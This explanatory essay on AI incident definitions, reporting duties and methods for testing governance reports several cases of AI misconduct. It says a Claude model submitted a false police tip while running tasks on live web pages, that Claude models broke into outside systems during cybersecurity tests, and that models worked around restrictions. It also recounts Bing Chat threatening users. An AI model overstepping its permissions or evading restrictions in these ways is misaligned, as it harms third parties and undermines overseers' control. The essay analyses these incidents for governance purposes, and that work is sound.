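Monitoring, human checks, reviews and audits all miss some errors. The organisation then has to find out what happened, tell the people who need to know and stop it from happening again. An incident is an event in which an AI system contributed to harm, such as the wrongful refusal sent to the family with the burst pipe. If the handler had noticed the misread date before approving the letter, the mistake would have been a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. Official definitions of incidents and near misses differ, which affects what anyone has to report.

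### Who has to report what

Sidhu and colleagues compare the main definitions of an AI incident. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, has one of the broadest. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, requires actual harm but sets no minimum for how serious it must be. The EU, California and New York cover only the most serious events, because their definitions trigger legal duties.

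| Definition | What counts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | An alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system | None, because reporting is voluntary |
| OECD "AI incident" | An event in which an AI system directly or indirectly harms health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment | None, because the definition is guidance for governments |
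| EU AI Act "serious incident" | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 days for a death, 15 days otherwise |
| "Critical safety incident" in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Death or injury after someone steals or alters a model's weights, or after developers lose control of a model; harm from a catastrophic risk; or a model deceiving its developer to evade controls in a way that materially raises that risk | California: 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York: 72 hours |

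An earlier version of New York's law counted only disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did a billion dollars of damage. The final version adopted California's definition. New York's governor announced the 72-hour limit when she signed the law in December 2025.

These deadlines start when an organisation learns of an incident, which may be long after it happened. An insurer that never looks for wrongful refusals therefore has nothing to report and cannot miss a deadline. For now, these legal duties probably do not apply to the insurer.

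### Three hard cases

Suppose a handler catches the misread date and pays the family. The AI Incident Database could include this near miss, but the OECD would class it as a "hazard", an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. The EU's definition excludes near misses. California's mostly does too, but a company may have to report that a model deceived its developer even if no one has been hurt.

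Suppose the payment agent rounds amounts down and underpays 6,000 claimants by four euros each. This harms property, so it fits the OECD's definition. The EU requires the harm to be serious, and it is unclear whether 6,000 trivial losses add up to one serious loss of 24,000 euros. If the error affected only claimants of one ethnic origin, it could count as a breach of fundamental rights even though the sums are small. The insurer would therefore have to compare groups of claimants to know whether it had anything to report.

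Finally, suppose the provider's new model misreads dates at 40 insurers, and each insurer wrongly refuses claims from five families. Sidhu and colleagues list how to count such a fault among the unsolved questions. It could be one incident, 40 or 200. Forty separate reports of five refusals would each look minor, while counting all 200 refusals in a database could make it look as if AI systems in general were getting worse. Recording one fault, 40 deployments and 200 families would be more informative than any single count.

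To do that, someone has to notice that the 40 reports describe the same fault. The reporting template that Sidhu and colleagues propose would help, because it asks for the model's name and version. It would help less if the provider had replaced the model without changing its name.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

In July 2026 Anthropic's AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The model was generating example tasks and carrying them out on randomly selected web pages when it filled in a form on a police website, saying that it might have information about the case. The tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators, according to the Associated Press's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

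Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed the tip along with other unintended actions on real websites, some run by government agencies. In most of these cases, a model that could not complete its task worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In Anthropic's view, the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

*Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the model sent the tip on 18 July, and that Anthropic discovered it on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The public report followed two days later. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

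### From detection to correction

Anthropic did not know about the tip for the first 72 of the 81 days before it called the police, so a stricter reporting deadline would have made little difference. The company then took nine days to tell the police, which would have met a 15-day limit but not New York's 72-hour limit. In any case, none of the legal definitions seems to cover the tip, since it injured nobody and did not raise a catastrophic risk.

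Anthropic found the tip through a search of old transcripts that it had begun in July for a different reason. The search concerned cybersecurity tests in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Anthropic staff first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three such incidents. In August, while gathering material for METR, the outside evaluator, staff came across a set of transcripts that the scan had missed, which included a fourth incident from January. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found no other incidents as severe as the first four.

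Even a company that keeps hundreds of millions of transcripts can miss an incident for seven months, partly because it has to guess where to look. Sidhu and colleagues find no agreement on how providers, deployers and others should share the work of detecting incidents. In this case, the police had the false tip in their records from the first night but had no reason to look for it.

Next, staff triage the events by deciding which are real and how urgent they are. According to *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026), Anthropic looked first for incidents as severe as the earlier break-ins and then for milder ones. That order is sensible, but it probably delayed the discovery of the tip.

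There is no standard scale for such decisions. The tip was minor by the harm it did but more serious by the harm it could have done, because detectives might have spent days on an invented witness or questioned an innocent person. Only the spam label prevented this, and the police have not explained why the tip received it. A company could grade near misses by what would have happened if the last barrier had failed, so that an incident isn't rated minor because of luck.

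Investigators then have to preserve the evidence before someone deletes it or repairs the system. Anthropic had the transcript, so it could establish what instructions the model had and what it wrote. The police could check this against their own copy. The insurer would need its traces and records of how it organised the work, such as who approved the new model and how many files the handler had that afternoon. Sidhu and colleagues warn that the memory systems of AI agents may not keep enough for an investigation, and that nobody has settled how to balance full records against privacy.

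Organisations also disagree about whether a report should explain an incident or simply tell an authority that something needs investigating. The European Commission's template asks for what went wrong and the likely cause, and leaves the definitive cause for a final report. The OECD's framework asks for detailed categories of cause from the start. The Commission's form also has an "end date" field but doesn't define it. For the misread dates, this could be the day the insurer fixed the intake agent or the day it paid the last family.

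The Commission's template would also be a problem for the insurer because it focuses on harm to users. The assistant harms claimants, but its users are arguably the claims handlers. The OECD's framework covers a wider range of people. Sidhu and colleagues propose a short initial report with later updates, in which the reporter marks each date and number as known, estimated or unknown.

Anthropic told each government agency involved, briefed the White House and published its findings, though these incident laws do not seem to have required any of this. But the report does not give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed or the share of runs with unintended actions, as Rijo points out, so outsiders can learn what kinds of thing went wrong but not how often.

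The instructions, as well as the model, seem to have contributed to the tip. Hutchinson reports that Anthropic had barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, giving personal data, buying things or sending anything destructive, but had not barred it from submitting forms. Anthropic describes most of the other cases as "persistence", meaning that the model works around an obstacle. The tip does not fit this description well, because the model faced no obstacle. Training a model to stop at restrictions would not help if the instructions left out the relevant restriction.

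The earlier break-ins also had a cause outside the model. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic has commissioned METR to investigate those incidents independently, with access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks.

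Researchers have several methods for analysing the causes of an incident. In fault-tree analysis, investigators start from the harm and work backwards through the combinations of events that could have produced it. A framework for AI agents sorts causes into features of the system (such as its training data), features of the situation (such as the tools the agent could use) and errors in how the agent understood the task. Investigators still have no settled way to use the results of many such analyses to warn of new kinds of failure.

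To correct the problem, Anthropic is changing how it trains its models and has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that new monitoring works reliably. The company says its new tools blocked every case in the report. The tools needed to pass that test, but it was an easy one because the developers already knew about those cases.

Sidhu and colleagues list open problems for definitions, categories, monitoring, reporting and analysis, but not for correction. They also examined the published safety frameworks of 11 AI developers and found that about half described a dedicated process for responding to incidents. The others may have unpublished processes.

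### What 480 public incidents can show

In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) make the largest attempt to connect incidents with governance duties. They started with 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database and kept those from 2020 to 2026 that were relevant to governing systems in use. After removing scams, deliberate misuse, misinformation and copyright disputes, they had 480 incidents. Software then searched the reports and database fields for signs that organisations had followed the EU AI Act, the NIST framework and the GDPR (the EU's data protection law). It labelled each incident compliant, partially compliant, non-compliant or lacking evidence.

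In 77.1 per cent of the incidents, the researchers found no evidence of the monitoring that the EU Act requires. They found no sign of a formal report in 82.9 per cent of the incidents to which they applied the Act's reporting duty. The best result was for withdrawing faulty systems, with 57.5 per cent of incidents leading to some kind of recall, suspension or removal, usually after the harm had become public. The researchers had too little evidence to reach any verdict under the GDPR for 92.2 per cent of the 219 relevant incidents.

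Internal monitoring detected only 24 of the 480 incidents, while journalists, users, researchers, regulators or court cases exposed the rest. The study's researchers rated 87.5 per cent of the internally detected incidents as compliant or partially compliant with the EU monitoring duty, compared with 5.3 per cent of the others. They call internal monitoring a "major compliance catalyst" and suggest that organisations introduce it first.

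This comparison does not show that monitoring causes compliance, because the two measurements overlap. The software used keywords about monitoring and the way the incident was detected to classify whether an organisation had monitored its system, so an incident caught by internal monitoring was likely to count as evidence of monitoring. A significance test cannot fix this, because the two labels would go together anyway if one was partly made from the other. On the NIST framework, where most of the duties examined were not about monitoring, the gap was much smaller, at 95.8 against 58.1 per cent.

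Public reports also leave out most of what happens inside a company. Suppose an insurer has 100 incidents, detects and fixes 90 without publicising them, and learns of the other ten from the newspapers. The database would contain only those ten, all detected by outsiders, and the insurer would look as if it had no monitoring. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge this bias. They also note that organisations with good monitoring may be better run in other ways, and that 24 cases is a small group.

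Many of the incidents also involved no legal duty to monitor. The sample begins in 2020, but the EU adopted the Act in 2024, and its duties for high-risk systems still do not apply. Other incidents happened outside the EU. "Non-compliant" here means that public reports showed no sign of a practice that the law may not have required at the time. The researchers say their labels are no substitute for a legal judgment, but they still project that compliance with the EU Act could rise from below 10 per cent to above 85 per cent if organisations monitored their systems, a projection the data cannot support.

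The study shows that when an AI failure becomes news, outsiders can often see whether the company withdrew the system but can rarely tell whether anyone was monitoring it beforehand.

### Broad or narrow reporting

Supporters of broad mandatory reporting want organisations to report every incident, however small, and every near miss. Some harms, like the 6,000 underpayments, look trivial individually but add up to something serious. An authority that received reports only of deaths and disasters would miss them.

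The main argument for narrow reporting is workload. If 1,000 organisations like the insurer each reported 100 errors a month, an authority would receive 100,000 reports. Reading them at half an hour each would take about 300 full-time staff, who could easily miss the few urgent ones. Broad duties may also discourage companies from looking for problems, since an insurer that rereads more claims will have more errors to report. But a weakness of narrow duties is that the company usually decides whether an event was serious enough to report.

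A mixed system seems better than individual reports or totals alone. Organisations could report each case of serious harm within days and send monthly totals for everything else, broken down by type of error and model version. The totals would need to include how many cases staff checked. Otherwise, a company that found ten errors in 10,000 checks would look worse than one that found two in 20.

California's SB 53 will provide some evidence about narrow reporting, because it requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to publish a yearly anonymised summary of critical safety incidents, starting in 2027. A low total could mean either that such incidents are rare or that developers don't notice or report them.

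### Near misses in aviation and medicine

In December 1974 a TWA airliner crashed into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident on the same approach. They reported it, and United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. The misread dates could spread in the same way if one of the 40 insurers noticed the fault, repaired its own intake agent and told nobody else.

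The crash led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots, controllers and other staff describe mistakes and close calls, and NASA removes their names before sharing the reports. The aviation regulator, which can fine pilots and suspend their licences, does not use the reports against the people who send them. It also generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report within ten days. These protections do not cover accidents or crimes.

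Protection of this kind can greatly increase the number of reports. After Denmark passed a law in 2001 that made reporting confidential and free from punishment, reports from its air traffic controllers rose from about 15 a year to more than 900. This shows that people had been keeping quiet, but not that flying became safer. American commercial aviation did become much safer over the following years, but airlines also installed better warning systems and improved their training, so it is hard to say how much the reports contributed.

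Medicine has had less success. In 2011 David Classen and colleagues reported that a systematic search of 795 patient records from three American hospitals had found 354 cases of harm, of which the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems had picked up four. The following year, the US health department's inspector general estimated that hospital reporting systems captured about 14 per cent of the harm to patients in Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. Hospitals had also made few changes to their policies or practices because of the reports. Doctors and nurses may not recognise an event as reportable, and they have little reason to file reports that rarely lead to change.

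Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted system for reporting near misses in AI. Such a system could help most with problems that only people notice, such as wrong dates that a handler keeps correcting without telling anyone. Protecting that handler from blame does the public little harm. The same protection is harder to justify for a company, which could use a confidential report to keep a known fault from customers and courts. Confidentiality should therefore cover near misses and the names of the staff who report them, but people who have been harmed should always be told.

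The organisation that receives the reports should also be separate from the one that imposes penalties, as NASA is from the aviation regulator. Much of the evidence about AI incidents is in logs rather than people's memories, so companies would have to search the logs for near misses as well as wait for staff to report them.

### How many incidents go unreported, and whether reports prevent repeats

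Nobody knows what share of AI incidents anyone reports, because the total is unknown. One way to estimate it is to compare two lists of the same kind of incident:

total ≈ (a × b) / m

where a and b are the numbers of incidents on the two lists and m is the number on both. Suppose complaints reveal 40 of the insurer's serious errors in a month, its monitors reveal 30, and 12 errors are on both lists. The estimated total is 40 × 30 / 12 = 100, so 42 errors are on neither list. If the insurer told a regulator about five, it would be reporting 5 per cent. The estimate assumes that being on one list does not make an error more likely to be on the other. Obvious errors tend to end up on both, in which case the true total is higher.

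It is also unknown whether reporting a fault prevents it from recurring. To find out, researchers would have to count how often reported faults recur per 100,000 cases, both in the organisation that reported them and in others that use the same model, and compare these rates with those for similar unreported faults. They would also need a consistent rule for what counts as the same fault, since a model that stops misreading dates on invoices might still misread them on medical letters.

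The time a warning takes to spread would be easier to measure. If one insurer reported the misread dates, researchers could record how many of the other 39 received the warning, how many tested their own systems and how many days each took to fix the fault. They could also count the families wrongly refused in the meantime.

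## How to test whether governance works

The insurer could monitor its assistant, review every new model and report its failures, and still not know whether this work prevents any wrongful refusals. To find out, someone has to compare what happened with what would have happened without this work. Few people have made that comparison for AI systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of AI risks, notes a lack of evidence on how far anyone can reduce those risks in real-world conditions.

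### Why the evidence is scarce

Serious errors are rare, and many are discovered late or not at all. If a new procedure prevented ten of the insurer's 100 monthly errors, even a perfect count would not reveal the improvement, because the count varies by about that much by chance. Solozobov notes that in regulated finance, six months or more can pass between noticing a possible problem and confirming it, and by then other things have changed too. Srivastava and Sah warn that organisations often credit an AI system with changes that came from the market, the season or a new way of working, and governance can get undeserved credit in the same way.

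Careful organisations also tend to adopt more governance, which makes governance look more effective than it is. Suppose half of all insurers are careful and make 50 serious errors per 100,000 claims, while the other half are careless and make 150. Four in five careful insurers hire an outside auditor, compared with one in five careless ones, and the audits have no effect on errors. The audited insurers will average 70 errors per 100,000 claims and the others 130. Governance can also look less effective than it is, for instance if most organisations hire an auditor only after a scandal.

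Companies have little reason to share the failures that researchers would need to study. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes a legal guide warning companies that an engineer's email about a design flaw may count against them in a lawsuit. The paper also describes Bing Chat, a Microsoft assistant that threatened some users in 2023. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes.

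Sometimes researchers lack good evidence that a mechanism even exists. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of public records that could verify compliance with fewer than 40 per cent of 45 US federal requirements on AI. Agencies may have met some of the others without publishing proof, but researchers can't measure what a requirement achieves until they know who followed it.

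### When a measure becomes a target

A good measure becomes less useful once people have something to gain from improving it. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who described a version of it in 1975. Suppose the insurer notices that teams that close alerts quickly make fewer errors, and starts paying a bonus for closing them within an hour. Handlers can earn the bonus by closing alerts without opening the file. Closing times will then improve, but the insurer can no longer use them to tell which teams make fewer errors.

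In the early 2000s, the British government told England's ambulance services to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening calls within eight minutes. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood reported in 2006 that about a third of the services had "corrected" some response times to bring them under the limit. AI makes some measures even easier to improve. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns against relying on measures such as speed, which can rise when people use an AI tool even if their skills have not improved.

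The insurer can limit the problem by having someone other than the people being judged do the measuring. Its auditor, rather than the team leaders, could reread a random sample of claims. Managers could use the results to compare procedures but not to set anyone's pay.

### Testing the whole chain

A mechanism prevents harm only if several steps work one after another, and studies usually test one step at a time. Suppose the insurer's monitor catches 90 per cent of bad claims, a handler recognises 80 per cent of those, and a correction follows in 70 per cent of the cases that the handler recognises. The share of bad claims that the insurer corrects is

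0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504

Of 100 bad claims, the monitor flags 90, the handler recognises 72 and the insurer corrects about 50. A monitor that flagged 99 per cent would raise the number corrected to only 55. Correcting 90 per cent of the recognised claims would raise it to 65, and might require only a clerk to chase payments.

Multiplying the three rates gives an exact result if each rate describes the claims that reach that step. If the insurer measured the rates in separate tests, on bad claims in general, it has to assume that the steps succeed or fail independently, which may be wrong. The insurer could correct as many as 70 of the 100 if every step fails on the same difficult claims, or as few as 40 if each step fails on different ones.

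Shared blind spots help in a chain like this, where every step has to work, but they do harm when one check is supposed to back up another. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system found 71 errors, the worst 30, and all of them together 93. Their misses overlapped only partly, so using several systems helped a good deal. But the seven errors that every system missed were all places where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Similarly, the insurer's checks might together catch a misread date but all overlook a missing page.

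### Planted errors

To test the whole chain, the insurer can invent claims with known right answers, mix them with real ones and count how many end in a correction. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes a similar test for AI developers that leave much of their work to AI agents. The developer would plant flaws, such as a backdoor in a code change, throughout its agents' work and measure the share that both its AI monitors and its staff miss. It would also record the time from the agent's action to the monitor's flag, from the flag to a human review, and from the review to a repair. Anthropic's study of dangerous commands tested only the approval step.

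The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has tested the federal health insurance marketplace in this way. Its staff invented people and applied for subsidised cover for them (*Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act*, 2025). The marketplace approved all four applicants from October 2024, and the government paid about $2,350 a month in subsidies for them. Eighteen of the 20 invented applicants for 2025 still had cover that September.

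The marketplace asked some of the 2024 applicants for documents to support their Social Security numbers, citizenship or income. GAO sent none, and the applicants got coverage anyway. A study of the document check alone might have counted these requests as successes, because the check had correctly flagged doubtful applications.

GAO cautions that its results are illustrative and do not apply to enrollees in general. Planted cases can show whether a chain stops a particular kind of error, but not how often that error happens or how much harm the chain prevents. They may also be easier or harder to spot than real errors, and people will tune their monitors to these cases unless the tester keeps them secret and varies them.

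Large organisations can plant errors without making them obvious. If the insurer added 100 bad claims to a month's 100,000, its error rate would rise from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000. If a firm with 2,000 claims a month added the same 100, about 5 per cent of its claims would contain errors, and its handlers would soon become more watchful.

### Randomised comparison of procedures

To measure harm in real cases, researchers can randomly assign the cases to different procedures, so that on average the groups differ only in the procedure. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden to two groups. In one group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, software determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, and helped them look for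 cancers.

The main outcome was interval cancer, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years of the last screening. It may reveal an error that everybody missed at the time, as an ombudsman's investigation can reveal a wrongful refusal. The rate was 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the AI-supported procedure and 1.76 with the usual one, a ratio of 0.88 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

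The researchers set out to show that the new procedure was at most 20 per cent worse, and they did. They could not show that it led to fewer interval cancers, because even this large trial had only about 82 cases in one group and 93 in the other. To have a good chance of confirming a difference that small, they would have needed about 590,000 women in each group.

Randomised trials in ordinary work are still rare in some fields. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, describes only one field trial of how AI risk assessments affect judges' decisions. The other studies it covers are laboratory experiments or analyses of existing records.

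Events during a trial can distort its results even when cases are assigned at random. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists several risks: people in the comparison group may use the AI tool anyway, colleagues may pass on what they have learned, and the provider may update the model partway through. The insurer would need its provider to keep one version of the model running until the trial ended. Even if the trial avoided these problems, its result would apply only to the model version, procedure and handlers tested.

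### How many claims a trial needs

Suppose the insurer wants to know whether a second check on each claim halves serious errors, from 0.1 to 0.05 per cent. It wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall if it is real, which statisticians call power. It also accepts a 5 per cent chance of finding a difference when there is none, which is the significance level. The number of claims in each group is then

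n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ is 0.001, p₂ is 0.0005, z₁ is 1.96 for the significance level and z₂ is 0.84 for the power. This gives about 47,000 claims per group, with around 47 errors in one group and 24 in the other. The table shows how the number grows when the conditions change.

| Trial | Claims per group | Time at 100,000 claims a month | Time at 2,000 claims a month |
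|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 47,000 | About a month | About 4 years |
| Significance level of 0.5 per cent | 80,000 | 7 weeks | 7 years |
| Counts only the 40 per cent of errors that lead to a complaint | 118,000 | 10 weeks | 10 years |
| Errors fall by a fifth instead of half | 353,000 | 7 months | 29 years |

The guidelines for AI trials recommend the stricter significance level for new causal claims. Finding the errors is harder than collecting the insurance claims, because rereading all 94,000 at ten minutes each would take about 15,700 hours. The insurer could avoid most of that work by counting only the errors that lead to complaints, but it would have to assume that the second check does not change who complains.

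The insurer may also have to assign whole teams, because handlers who sit together share a supervisor and copy each other's habits. Claims from the same team are partly alike, so each one adds less information. The number of claims needed rises by a factor called the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of claims per team, and ρ is the share of the variation between claims that comes from differences between teams. Suppose the insurer has 50 teams that each handle 2,000 claims a month, and a typical team's error rate is 50% above or below the average. That makes ρ about 0.00025. After a month the design effect is 1.5, so the 50,000 claims in each group provide only as much information as about 33,000 independent claims. The insurer would have to run the test for nearly eight weeks and collect about 89,000 claims per group.

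An insurer with the same workload but only ten teams could not gather enough information however long its trial ran, because the five teams in each group would provide at most as much information as 20,000 independent claims (5 / 0.00025). The insurer would need to recruit other insurers or make better use of what it knows about each team.

### Staggered introduction across teams

One way to do that is to compare each team with its own past. The insurer could measure errors in all 50 teams, then introduce the second check in ten more teams each month, in random order. Until the last group joins, researchers can also compare teams that have the check with teams still waiting for it each month. Managers may accept this more readily than an ordinary trial because every team eventually gets the check.

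Arvid Haugen and colleagues used this design to test the World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist at two Norwegian hospitals, in a study published in 2015. Complications occurred in 19.9 per cent of 2,212 operations without the checklist and 11.5 per cent of 2,263 operations with it. Deaths fell from 1.6 to 1.0 per cent, but that difference could have been due to chance.

A company could test a new approval rule by introducing it in stages and measuring its effect, since companies often introduce AI tools this way. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied the gradual rollout of an AI assistant to about 5,000 customer-service agents and estimated that it helped them resolve 15 per cent more problems an hour. Their study measured the tool rather than its governance, and the company had not chosen the rollout order at random.

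The main weakness is that more teams have the procedure as time passes, so anything else that improves results over those months can be mistaken for its effect. Comparing teams within the same month reduces this problem but does not remove it if the provider replaces the model in month three, because the early teams will have started the check with one model and the late teams with another.

### Before and after a law

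A law usually takes effect for everyone on the same day, so researchers need to compare the results with those from a place that did not adopt it. In 2013 New York State began to require hospitals to follow protocols for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and to report how they treated it. Jeremy Kahn and colleagues (2019) compared about a million sepsis admissions in New York and four other states. Deaths in hospital within 30 days fell from 26.3 to 22.0 per cent in New York, but they also fell from 22.0 to 19.1 per cent in the other states.

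Much of New York's improvement might therefore have happened without the law. After adjusting for differences in patients and hospitals and for earlier trends, the researchers estimated that New York's death rate in the tenth quarter was 3.2 percentage points lower than expected (95 per cent confidence interval 1.0 to 5.4). This estimate assumes that New York would otherwise have followed the same path as the other states, which nobody can check directly.

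Researchers also need to know whether people did what a rule required. From 2010 Ontario made hospitals report publicly on their use of the surgical checklist. David Urbach and colleagues (2014) examined more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the province, before and after each hospital adopted the checklist. The death rate fell from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent and the complication rate from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent, but both changes could be due to chance. The hospitals reported using the checklist almost every time. The checklist may do less than the Norwegian trial suggested, or staff in Ontario may have ticked the boxes without making the checks.

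Some AI laws will be hard to study this way. California and New York regulate the same few developers, whose models people use everywhere, so researchers have no unaffected place to compare. The EU's duties for high-risk systems may be easier to study, because many of them fall on employers, lenders and other deployers in particular countries. These duties have been postponed until December 2027, so researchers have time to measure how often such systems go wrong before they begin. Researchers had no such baseline for New York City's Local Law 144, because most of the public figures on hiring tools came from disclosures under the law.

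### Separate reviewers, same file

The cheapest of these designs is to give the same file to several reviewers who do not know each other's answers. *Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, describes a test in which an insurance company's claims adjusters independently valued the same cases. The median difference between two adjusters was 43 per cent of their average, as if one had valued a claim at $8,000 and the other at $12,400. The company's executives had expected about 10 per cent.

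Disagreement between reviewers is a warning for every other kind of study, because researchers often use reviewers' judgements as ground truth. Reviewers can also agree and still be wrong. Suppose the people who reread claims for the insurer's trial find every real error but also label one correct decision in 1,000 as a serious error. These false errors would appear in both groups and obscure the difference between them, so the trial would need about 110,000 claims per group instead of 47,000.

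### Acting before the evidence exists

Good studies take years, and governments have to make decisions in the meantime. Rishi Bommasani and sixteen colleagues argued in *A Path for Science and Evidence based AI Policy* (2024) that policy should rest on a scientific understanding of AI's risks and how to reduce them. They wanted the evidence of risk behind "highly committal policy" to meet "a high evidentiary standard", because major laws passed without that understanding may do more harm than good. Green's findings on human oversight support this argument, because governments had required people to check algorithms before anyone tested whether they could.

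Casper and colleagues reply that a high standard of evidence can prevent that evidence from ever appearing, because companies hold much of it and have reasons to keep it private. The tobacco and fossil-fuel industries delayed rules for decades by calling for more research. Existing evidence also favours risks that are familiar and easy to measure. A short run of successes cannot rule out a high risk. The space shuttle Challenger had completed nine missions before it broke apart in 1986, and nine successes in a row are statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to 28 per cent.

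They also point out that five of the seventeen signatories of the 2024 statement had company ties that the statement did not disclose. A later version mentions unlisted affiliations without giving details. These undisclosed ties are a good reason to read the statement critically, but they do not show that the argument is wrong.

Casper and colleagues propose separating two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with AI, while process rules govern how they do it, for example by requiring them to register models, document risks, monitor systems in use and report incidents. A lack of evidence can justify postponing a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt process rules, which produce the missing information. Casper and colleagues list 15 such measures and consider the burden light. That seems right for the large developers they have in mind, but less so for a firm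 that handles 2,000 claims a month.

The two sides now agree more than they seem to. By 2025 Bommasani and many of the same colleagues were also urging governments to require more disclosure and to protect outside researchers. The two sides may still disagree about how much evidence is needed to justify a burdensome restriction.

Governments can test whether a process rule works by building a comparison into it. A monitoring report alone does not show what would have happened without monitoring. California's workplace safety agency chose some firms in dangerous industries for inspection at random. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson (2012) compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones and found that inspection reduced injuries by 9.4 per cent. An AI regulator that cannot inspect everyone in its first year could also choose by lottery, and would learn, at little extra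 cost, whether its inspections work.

No trial will ever be large enough to test rules against the rarest harms. If a harm occurs once in ten million uses, researchers would need about 470 million uses in each group to detect that a rule had halved it. Such rules have to rest on weaker evidence, such as planted errors and near misses. When that evidence leaves several credible possibilities open, *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes that assessors should ask whether the same action would be justified under each of them. Recording every change of model passes easily, because the record is useful whether new models turn out to be safer or more dangerous. A permanent ban on automatic refusals would be harder to defend on this test.

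### Who would supply the data

No organisation has all the data these studies need. The insurer knows what its assistant decided, which decisions handlers reversed and which families it later paid. The provider knows when the model changed. Ombudsmen and courts learn about some of the errors the insurer missed, and regulators know whom they inspected and when.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies track defects in the research and development work that AI does for them. For each piece of work, a company would record whether a person reviewed it, how much AI helped with the review, what defects were found and how serious they were. It would then report the share of work with defects and how long the defects took to find. The insurer could keep the same record for a random sample of claims.

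Lawsuits are an unreliable way to get such data. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) finds that difficulty obtaining evidence often determines whether a case against an AI system can proceed, and that many cases end before trial. Even people who gain access to a company's information may lack the necessary expertise, which is increasingly concentrated in AI companies. Reuel and colleagues list access to models, datasets and usage logs among the field's unsolved technical problems.

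Health research has a partial answer to the privacy problem. England's OpenSAFELY platform lets researchers analyse tens of millions of patients' records without reading them. Researchers write their programs using dummy data, the platform runs the programs where the real records are stored, and staff check the results before releasing them. Insurers could do the same with claim files. Rare errors would again be difficult, because a table that divides 47 errors by region and type of claim will soon have cells containing a single family.

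Trade secrets are easier to protect, because researchers mostly need to know when a model changed, not how. A provider could give each version a code name and keep the details private. Casper and colleagues suggest that developers give authorities their full documents and publish redacted copies.

Small firms would have to pool their data. Forty-seven firms with 2,000 claims each could complete the insurer's basic trial in a month, and a regulator could combine their figures and publish only the totals. If taking part were voluntary, the firms with the most errors would probably stay away, so the results would cover only the careful ones.
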